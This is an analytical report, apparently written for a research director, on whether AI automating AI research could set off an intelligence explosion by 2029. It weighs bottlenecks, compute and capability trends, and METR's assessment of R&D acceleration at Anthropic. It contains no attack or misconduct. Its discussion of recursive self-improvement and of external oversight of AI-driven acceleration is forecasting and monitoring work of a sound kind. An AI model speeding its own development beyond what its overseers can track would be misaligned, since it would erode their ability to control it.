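1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

If AI does 90% of the work on a research project and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project goes 5.3 times as fast when AI works ten times as fast as people. At a hundred times human speed, the project goes 9.2 times as fast, and with instantaneous AI, only ten times as fast. To make research a hundred times faster, AI would have to take over at least 99% of the work.

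This arithmetic is certain, but the 10% figure may be wrong. A company could also move the people who used to do the other 90% onto the remaining tasks. With ten times as many people on those tasks and λ = 0.5, the tasks would take about a third as long, and the ceiling would rise from ten to about 32. That works only if the displaced staff have the right skills, and it is less likely to work if the remaining task is judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Researchers call this skill "taste" and often name it as a weakness of current AI.

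Automation can also continue during the acceleration, and each time the human share halves, the ceiling doubles. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in a mathematical model, bottlenecks of this kind do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they would slow progress, though they mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

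The difficulty of the last few tasks is a large part of why the director put the chance that AI can do all of AI research in time at only 25%. She should be careful not to count that difficulty again by also lowering the 20% chance that full automation leads to an explosion.

### Growth spurts

AI may improve some parts of model training much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. They consider a training process with two necessary steps whose computing costs add up:

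1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps. Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, so that A is 1 and each step uses half of the computing power. Suppose also that AI can improve only the second step. Making that step ten times as efficient raises A to 1.8, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises A to 1.98. A can never exceed 2, because the first step still needs as much computing power as before. A 1% gain in A₂ raises A by 0.5% at the start, but by only 0.09% after the tenfold improvement.

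Some steps also have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs a model on its chips already achieves 50% of the theoretical maximum, its efficiency can at most double.

An experiment at METR offers an early example of quickly diminishing returns. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train as fast as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general.

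Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can check a result cheaply, as when they make a model run faster, and less with new network architectures, which are expensive to test. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, this is a serious problem for the loop, because a single change of architecture accounts for 72% of the past gains they reconstructed. AI could become very good at making small improvements without bringing the next big one any sooner. But the next big gain may not come from a new architecture, and we cannot infer from one historical case how often such changes occur.

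From outside, the start of a growth spurt could look exactly like the start of an intelligence explosion. To tell them apart, the director would need to know whether AI was improving the whole training process or only the parts that are easiest to check.

### Data and waiting time

High-quality training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. In programming and mathematics, companies have partly solved this by letting a model make many attempts at a problem and training it on the results. AI research suits this approach fairly well, since an automated researcher can change a training method and measure the effect. In biology, by contrast, checking an answer may require a slow and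 expensive laboratory experiment.

Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from better data. According to one analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, most algorithmic progress helped models get more out of the data they had, in which case a data shortage might not be serious. Beren Millidge instead attributes most algorithmic progress to better data. If Millidge is right, some of the gains may be hard to repeat, because a company can filter poor text out of its training data only once. Exercises that models practise on after their main training are a more promising source of further gains, because companies are still learning to make them and AI could help design new ones.

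Even with enough chips and data, a frontier training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues mention that a company can avoid this wait by improving an existing model after its main training, or shorten it by using more efficient algorithms in the next run. But the more of an efficiency gain the company uses to save time, the less it can use to make a more capable model. If efficiency quadruples, a 12-week run could take three weeks, but the resulting model would be no better than the old method would have produced in 12.

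Some research steps also have to be done in sequence, which could slow the loop, according to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If ten week-long experiments each depend on the result of the one before, they take ten weeks whether the laboratory has a hundred researchers or a million. Chan and colleagues add that economists have mostly tested their equations on growth of a few percent a year. It is uncertain whether the equations would still hold if the workforce grew a hundredfold in months.

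### Narrow progress and slow adoption

The narrow capabilities that drive the loop could improve faster than the broad ones if gains in algorithmic efficiency helped other skills less and less. For example, if the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency doubled but each 1% gain did half as much for a model's ability to run a clinical trial, that ability would improve no faster than before.

Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to favour work that a computer can check, including software, games and mathematics. AI might solve famous mathematical problems while making little progress in messier subjects. But the acceleration might not stay narrow. An AI system working only to improve its benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help in almost every field.

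In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for gradual change. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations change slowly. Developers must first turn a capable model into a reliable product, which then achieves little until its users reorganise their work around it. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories. Where errors are dangerous, developers also need long periods of real-world testing, which is one reason self-driving cars took so many years to reach ordinary streets.

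Recent business surveys fit this view. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

The argument about slow adoption is much stronger for the wider economy than for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research before customers adopt it. Slow adoption would weaken the loop only if a company needed customer revenue to keep going, or if its models had to learn some things from real use. The institute's funders and clients may change their habits slowly even if an explosion has begun, so the director cannot assume that a breakthrough in 2028 would upset her budget that year.

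### Revenue as a way around the limits

Several of these obstacles are most severe when the stock of chips is fixed. But better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which companies use to buy more chips and data. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model this economic loop together with a technological one, in which progress in one field of research helps the others. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

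World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* expresses the condition in money. Growth explodes if each dollar the economy spends running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. In the version by Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates if the strengths of the separate loops add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 would fade by itself, but revenue spent on chips and data could add another 0.5, for a total of 1.1. A low estimate of r for software therefore does not rule out a broader explosion.

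Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* considers three loops separately and roughly estimates the chance that each is enough to sustain an acceleration: about 50% for software, about 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing technology, and about 80% for producing more chips. These estimates are based on qualitative arguments. Software, the fastest loop, gets the lowest odds. Trammell and Korinek's review of economic research similarly concludes that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research might not.

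The economic loop has limits of its own. AI companies fund much of their spending with money from investors who expect future revenue, and those investors can change their minds before it arrives. Investment also cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. More chips may not relieve the shortage of experiments either. If a company doubles both its computing power and the size of its frontier models, it can run the same number of near-frontier experiments as before.

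If the conditions in the simulation were met in January 2028, its six-year limit would fall at the end of 2033, although growth would speed up well before then. The director's forecast question closes at the end of 2029, so the economic loop matters mainly because it could keep a software loop supplied with chips. Some delays would affect her forecast as much as outright prevention. An explosion that begins in 2031 would count as "no", but it would still matter for the next lease.

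| Limit | Prevents, delays or narrows an explosion? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | Prevents a software-only explosion if researchers cannot replace experiments with better planning; extra chips could turn this into a delay | Weak: 27 observations and two opposite answers |
| Algorithms that need large training runs | Prevents a software-only explosion if researchers cannot find methods suited to fixed hardware; otherwise delays it | Moderate for progress up to 2023, weak for what researchers could do instead |
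| Tasks AI cannot do | Delays it by capping the speed-up until AI can do them; prevents it if some essential tasks stay out of reach | The arithmetic is certain, but there are almost no data on the tasks |
| Uneven progress within AI research | Can stop an acceleration early, leaving a growth spurt | Weak: mostly theory, with one small experiment |
| Data | Narrows it to subjects where AI can check its own work | Moderate for the shortage of internet text, weak for how far other data can replace it |
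| Long training runs and experiments done in sequence | Delays it | Good on the length of current runs, with no direct evidence on how much they would slow an explosion |
| Slow adoption and real-world testing | Narrows it to AI companies at first and delays the wider effects | Fairly strong for past technologies, weak for AI far beyond today's |

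## What trends in compute and capability show

Public data on computing power and model performance might show a change if the loop had already begun to sustain itself, or if one of these limits had already stopped it. The data rule out a collapse in the pace of progress over the past two years, and probably a sudden doubling early in 2026, but they are much less useful for working out what sets the pace.

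### Chips, data centres and spending

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a surge in demand for Nvidia's H100 chip. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but this slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

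Epoch AI estimates that the stock of chips in use tripled in 2025. If chip sales keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in the stock will slow towards the same rate, because the latest year's purchases will come to make up about 60% of the stock. The leading AI companies have expanded faster than the industry. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and more efficient chips brought the growth in its computing power to about 4x a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

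| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 |
| Stock of AI computing power worldwide | 3x | 2025 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3x | since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3x | latest estimate, November 2026 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4x | latest estimate, November 2026 |
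| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5x | since 2020 |

The last row matters most for capability and is the least certain for 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, but the largest training run it has estimated is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If the trend continued, the largest run by November 2026 would be almost nine times that size. Outsiders can't check this because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, there is little data on the training compute of models released since 2024.

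Training compute may not be able to keep growing 5x a year. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, which is only 3.3x a year. Companies can make up the difference by training for longer or linking several sites, but they can't do so forever.

Chip counts can also understate how much work the chips do. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. An automated research workforce could therefore grow much faster than the stock of chips it runs on.

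### Algorithmic efficiency is what is left over

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They measure how much capability has risen, subtract what larger training runs should have contributed, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Economists estimate technological progress in the same way, as the growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies this method to METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew 3.3x a year. The paper estimates that 1% more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%, so growth of 3.3x requires about 14 times as much effective compute. If training compute grew fourfold a year, algorithms must have supplied the remaining factor of 3.4. The paper's own calculation, which uses compute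 estimates for individual models, puts the algorithmic factor at 3.5x a year.

The 3.5x estimate has a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. Other central estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5x for small models to 10x for the whole model-building process. Any error in the compute figure also changes the remainder attributed to algorithms. In the example above, if training compute had grown eightfold, algorithms would have contributed only 1.7x.

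Outsiders can't measure algorithmic efficiency without knowing how much compute companies used to train their latest models. This is a serious gap for anyone watching for an intelligence explosion, because a sharp rise in efficiency would be one of the earliest signs that AI was speeding up AI research.

### The capability measures

Epoch AI based the ECI on nearly 40 benchmarks at launch. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability together, which lets Epoch AI compare models that took different tests. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

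The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI gets this figure by fitting a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a new record between then and June 2026. The line for non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, using data back to 2021, found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, with the change in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives 14.

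Epoch AI fitted the line before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out, so the model's score tests it. The line implied a record of 165.3 (90% interval 162 to 171) on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing Astra. Astra scored 166.

A single score hides differences that matter for the loop. Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's separate index for mathematics. It scored 164 on the one for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, and software engineering is closer than mathematics to the daily work of AI research.

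METR's time horizon has also been growing faster, but the test can no longer reliably measure the best models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR then reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so measuring it requires enough tasks that the model fails, and the current set has too few long ones. Any further acceleration since spring 2026 might therefore not show up in this measure.

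METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes that an AI system able to complete tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, even if it could not do everything. The time horizon could therefore rise sharply without an intelligence explosion.

### Why progress sped up in 2024

The faster growth in capability since 2024 may reflect the arrival of reasoning models rather than AI speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and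 improved two to three times as fast.

Within a few months, companies began giving models more computing power to answer questions, using much more reinforcement learning after the main training stage, and training models to write out their reasoning. None of these changes requires AI to do research. A company that has spent little on a new kind of training can increase that spending tenfold in a year without increasing its total budget tenfold, so a new method can bring several years of unusually fast progress.

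The pattern across subjects fits this explanation. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, did not accelerate. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. But the measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change.

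Epoch AI found that several upward-bending curves, as well as straight lines, predicted well on each measure, so the data do not show whether the pace is steady or slowly rising. On the ECI, the best score rose at about 12.6 points a year between December 2024 and December 2025, and at about 15 points a year from then until Astra. That could be a slight acceleration, but the 90% interval for a single model's score is typically 4 to 6 points wide, which is more than enough to produce the difference.

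### Two explanations for a steady line

If the ECI keeps rising by 14 or 15 points a year, growing inputs could explain the rise without any self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), so exponential growth in effective compute produces a straight line on the index. Tenfold growth adds 6.5 × ln 10, or about 15 points. Effective compute would grow tenfold in a year if training compute grew 4x and algorithms became 2.5x as efficient.

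This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because training compute was growing about as fast before September 2024, when the index rose by only 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The formula would have been badly wrong for that period, so its current fit shows only that input growth is a plausible explanation for the current pace.

The ECI could also rise steadily while the feedback loop from AI doing AI research gets stronger. Suppose training compute grows 5x in one year and efficiency grows 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. The next year, a chip shortage cuts training compute growth to 2.5x, but AI systems doing research double efficiency growth to 6x. Effective compute again grows 15x and the ECI rises by the same amount, though AI is doing far more of the work. To tell the two explanations apart, the director would have to track the inputs as well as the score.

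| Observation | If growing inputs drive progress | If acceleration is self-sustaining | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of the ECI | Steady while inputs grow steadily | Rises, perhaps slowly at first | About 14 points a year since September 2024 |
| After a new method arrives | One speed-up, then a steady or slowing pace | Further speed-ups, closer together | One clear speed-up, in 2024 |
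| Growth in computing power slows | Capability growth slows with it | Capability growth holds up or rises | No clear test, since companies do not publish their training compute |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Grows as fast as research spending allows | Grows faster each year | Unknown since 2024 |

Record-setting models, larger data centres and higher spending make headlines, but they fit both explanations equally well. Growing inputs would produce them whether or not the loop sustained itself.

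### How long a change would take to show

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the observation favours neither.

If the ECI's pace doubled in early March 2026, from 15 points a year to 30, the index would be only 3.75 points higher after a quarter than if the pace had stayed at 15. Successive record models often differ by 1 to 3 points, so a single early or late release could hide most of that difference. After half a year, the difference would be 7.5 points.

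Suppose the record rises exactly as much as the steady pace implies. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s points, and the two hypotheses differ by d points, the likelihood ratio in favour of the steady pace is:

exp(d² / 2s²)

With s = 3, close to the spread in Epoch AI's forecasts for the next record model, the ratio is 2.2 after a quarter and 23 after half a year. Doubling the wait doubles d but adds little error, because the errors come from scoring and release dates. Since the formula squares d, half a year of data is worth as much as four separate quarters.

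The actual figures closely match this example. GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 158.6 on 5 March 2026, and Astra scored 166 182 days later, a rise of about 7.4 points. The steady pace would have produced a rise of 7.5 points, and the doubled pace 15. The ratio is therefore about 23 to 1 against a sudden doubling in March, or about 6 to 1 if the standard deviation is 4 points instead of 3.

Over a shorter period, the same data would have been misleading. No model beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 between 9 June and the release of Astra. In late August, an observer might have concluded that progress was stalling because the record was 2.5 points below the trend line, but a week later the record was slightly above it.

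A self-sustaining acceleration would probably start more gradually than a sudden doubling. If the pace had climbed evenly from 15 to 30 points a year between March 2026 and March 2027, it would have added fewer than 2 extra points by September 2026, and the likelihood ratio would have been only 1.2. After the full year, the ratio would have reached 23 to 1.

The director can combine these possibilities. Suppose she thinks that, if a self-sustaining acceleration had begun by March, there would be a 20% chance of a sudden doubling, a 30% chance of a gradual one and a 50% chance that the ECI would not show it yet. Compared with the steady hypothesis, the likelihood of the observed rise is:

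0.2 × 1/23 + 0.3 × 1/1.2 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.76

The observed rise therefore favours steady growth by only about 1.3 to 1. It is even weaker evidence about loops that start in 2027, 2028 or 2029, which her 5% also covers. The steady trend in 2026 gives her little reason to lower that estimate, and faster ECI growth than in 2023 gives her just as little reason to raise it.

### What slower growth in computing power would do

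Whitfill and colleagues work out what the input-driven explanation implies if companies cannot keep buying computing power at the current rate. They start from the Jones equation but make computing power for experiments the only input to research. Algorithmic efficiency then grows in proportion to computing power, and so does the time horizon:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

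If computing power grows 2x a year instead of 4x, its growth rate halves on a logarithmic scale, and the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven. With human researchers added to the model, halving the growth of computing power still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

This works only if the constant c stays the same over time. To test part of that assumption, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms at every size. On logarithmic axes, the time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line, with a similar slope in both families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not regard the test as decisive.

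They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening in the test is real, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

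The 2033 date already looks too late. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, the horizon would reach one month in spring 2028 at the old seven-month doubling time, or in early 2027 at the 89-day doubling time. Either way, the milestone comes before most of the projected slowdown. Slower growth in computing power would mainly affect later, more demanding milestones, so it matters more for the last year of the director's budget than for the first.

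The forecast is also not evidence against an intelligence explosion, because its assumptions rule out one driven by software alone. It does suggest a good test of the input-driven explanation, which would be hard to defend if the rate of growth in computing power halved and capability kept improving at the same pace.

### How far ahead to extend a trend

Past extrapolations have been accurate until researchers found a better method, and inaccurate afterward. In its 2025 paper, METR started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, assumed a doubling time of 218 days, and calculated that horizons would reach one month in autumn 2029, 4.8 years after o1's release. The same calculation implied a horizon of just under three hours by March 2026, but the measured value was at least 16 hours, although METR had revised its tasks in the meantime. METR described the calculation as naive and warned that such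 forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. It also noted that substantial automation of AI research could shorten the doubling time, and its researchers thought such automation likely once horizons reached tens of hours.

Similarly, the ECI trend for non-reasoning models, extended to September 2025, gives a score of about 139, but GPT-5 had already reached 150 in August. That 11-point error equals more than nine months of progress at the current pace.

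The ECI data since the start of 2023 contain one clear break in about four years. If breaks arrive at random at that rate, there is about a 78% chance of none in the next year and about a 47% chance of none in the next three years. One event is too few to estimate a rate well, and the next break could be a slowdown. Even without a break, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ECI score of a record model on 1 January 2027 is 166 to 176, which spans more than eight months of progress.

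The director can reasonably use the present pace as her default for 2027. By 2029, that pace is about as likely to have changed as to have continued, so she also needs at least one slower and one faster scenario.

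## How much AI speeds up AI research now

At least one leading company, Anthropic, is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it was a year ago, and AI is probably the main reason. Most of the figures the director hears will be much larger. For example, she may hear that engineers ship eight times as much code, or that researchers feel twelve times as productive. These figures measure individual steps in improving a model, and much of the gain at one step does not carry over to the next.

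### Code

AI systems wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code per engineer has also risen, to eight times the average for 2021 to 2025. Neither figure measures how useful the code was. An AI agent may write longer programs for the same job, and engineers may ask for programs they would not have bothered to write by hand.

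A randomised trial from early 2025 shows how badly people can misjudge the help they get from AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each of 246 tasks from the developers' own projects. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected to be 24% faster and afterwards still believed AI had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the 19% slowdown is only of historical interest, but the developers' mistaken belief is a good reason to be careful with later self-reports.

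METR has since found such trials harder to run. According to METR (2026), some developers kept tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed them up, so the study missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Others now run several agents at once. If a developer finishes three tasks in two hours, it is unclear whether each task took two hours or 40 minutes. METR is changing the design and exploring alternatives, including automated analysis of what coding agents did.

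### Whole tasks

Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development that its models complete with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the percentages are less certain than the fact that the share increased.

Even if the 26% is right, it does not mean that research is 26% of the way to an explosion. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people then did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with much of the other 74%, which would raise the speedup, but the first quarter of the work that a company hands over to AI is probably the easiest.

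AI does best on tasks with a clear score. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. Models are also getting better at judging what to do next. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

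Open-ended research is a harder test. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that did better, producing a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. However, workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference, and a reviewer usually knows less about a question than someone who has spent months on it. Two case studies and one workshop paper are too little evidence to say how often AI can do such work.

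OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But by OpenAI's own measurements, people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Yet OpenAI's staff clearly find the agents worth using. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power it uses to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Results could be flat while use grows, because staff can use agents far more on the jobs that agents already do well. A share can also grow 100-fold and still be small, for example by rising from 0.05% to 5%.

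### What researchers get done

Most estimates of how much AI raises researchers' overall output come from asking the researchers. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent thought that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by a factor of 3. Speed can rise more than value when people use AI mainly for less important tasks. Answering the same question for three dates, respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027.

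Anthropic's staff give higher figures. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, they estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

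METR regards the October figure as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff put little effort into answering informal polls and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and question framing. The upward trend is more believable than any single figure, since the same people probably make similar mistakes each time.

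Researchers' output can also be estimated from the amount of code they produce. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argues that eight times as much code implies that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. Since the amount of code rose eightfold, researchers must have found uses for far more code per project. In a standard economic formula that gives code and other work equal weight, eight times the code with the same amount of other work yields √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

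The conclusion depends on each new line being as useful as the old ones. One reader of Kwa's note objected that easier coding may just let a team test more product ideas without finding good ones much more often. If only a quarter of the new code is as useful as the old, researchers have twice as much useful code, and the same formula gives an output of only 1.4x.

### Why eight times the code can mean a fifth more progress

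If Kwa's reasoning is right, researchers get 2.8 times as much done, but they still need computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill assumed that, at OpenAI, staff have a weight of one-third in research effort and computing power has two-thirds. With those weights, effort would rise by a factor of 2.8^(1/3), or about 1.4. If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise triple each year, it would then grow 1.4 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, which is about 4.7-fold a year.

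Better algorithms are only part of what makes models more capable. If the company also increases its training compute fourfold each year by buying chips, its researchers' extra output doesn't speed up that part. Effective compute then grows about 19-fold in a year, instead of the 12-fold (3 × 4) it would have grown without the extra output. On a logarithmic scale, the scale that matters for the ECI, progress is only about 1.2 times as fast.

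The result depends heavily on the weights, and researchers disagree about them. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that doubling overall progress by making staff more productive would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that speeding up all of the staff's work about fivefold would be enough, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at about eightfold. If the relationship between productivity and progress is a simple power law in each case, a true 4x uplift would make progress 1.3 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate, 1.6 times by the AI Futures Project's and 1.8 times by Redwood Research's. Redwood Research doubts that the uplift was 4x.

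### The pace of progress itself

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) avoids most of these conversions by looking at the models directly. For 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data, including training records and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but Infobae reports that METR thinks it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

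METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that METR did not think any of them could explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

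This is far more than the 1.2x in the worked example. With the weights used there, researchers would have to be about 16 times as productive for a 1.7x gain, more than even Anthropic's staff claim. So either those weights understate the effect of AI, perhaps because agents also help researchers get more out of each experiment, or METR's estimate is too high.

There are good reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and METR notes that the earlier pace may have been unusually low. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that revealing what drives the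 speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

Anthropic's assessments have moved towards METR's. In August it did not believe its models had doubled the pace, and in September it still found no sustained doubling. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes estimates of at least 1.5x from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x from a later one for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7x estimate because it includes newer, unreleased models. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for doubling the pace. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects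 from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, gives another reason not to wait for official announcements. METR finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed its early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The director can expect public statements to lag behind events by some months.

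The ECI's public record is poor evidence about whether a doubling happened inside Anthropic. The record has risen at a nearly steady pace, which implies odds of about 23 to 1 against a sudden doubling in March 2026. Those odds still hold for the public record, but it covers only the best released model from any company, so it leaves out three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. A company can also speed up for some time without setting records. If it starts 10 points behind the record and gains 30 points a year while the record gains 15, it needs eight months to catch up.

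METR's finding falls short of the director's definition of an intelligence explosion but comes close to Ho and Whitfill's looser one, several years of progress in a single year, so she can expect some people to announce that the explosion has begun. METR's interviews suggest that most of the gain still comes from AI assisting people, although METR sees signs that work AI does entirely on its own will soon matter more. This evidence bears mainly on her 25% chance that AI can do all of AI research in time, and less on the 20% chance that an explosion follows.

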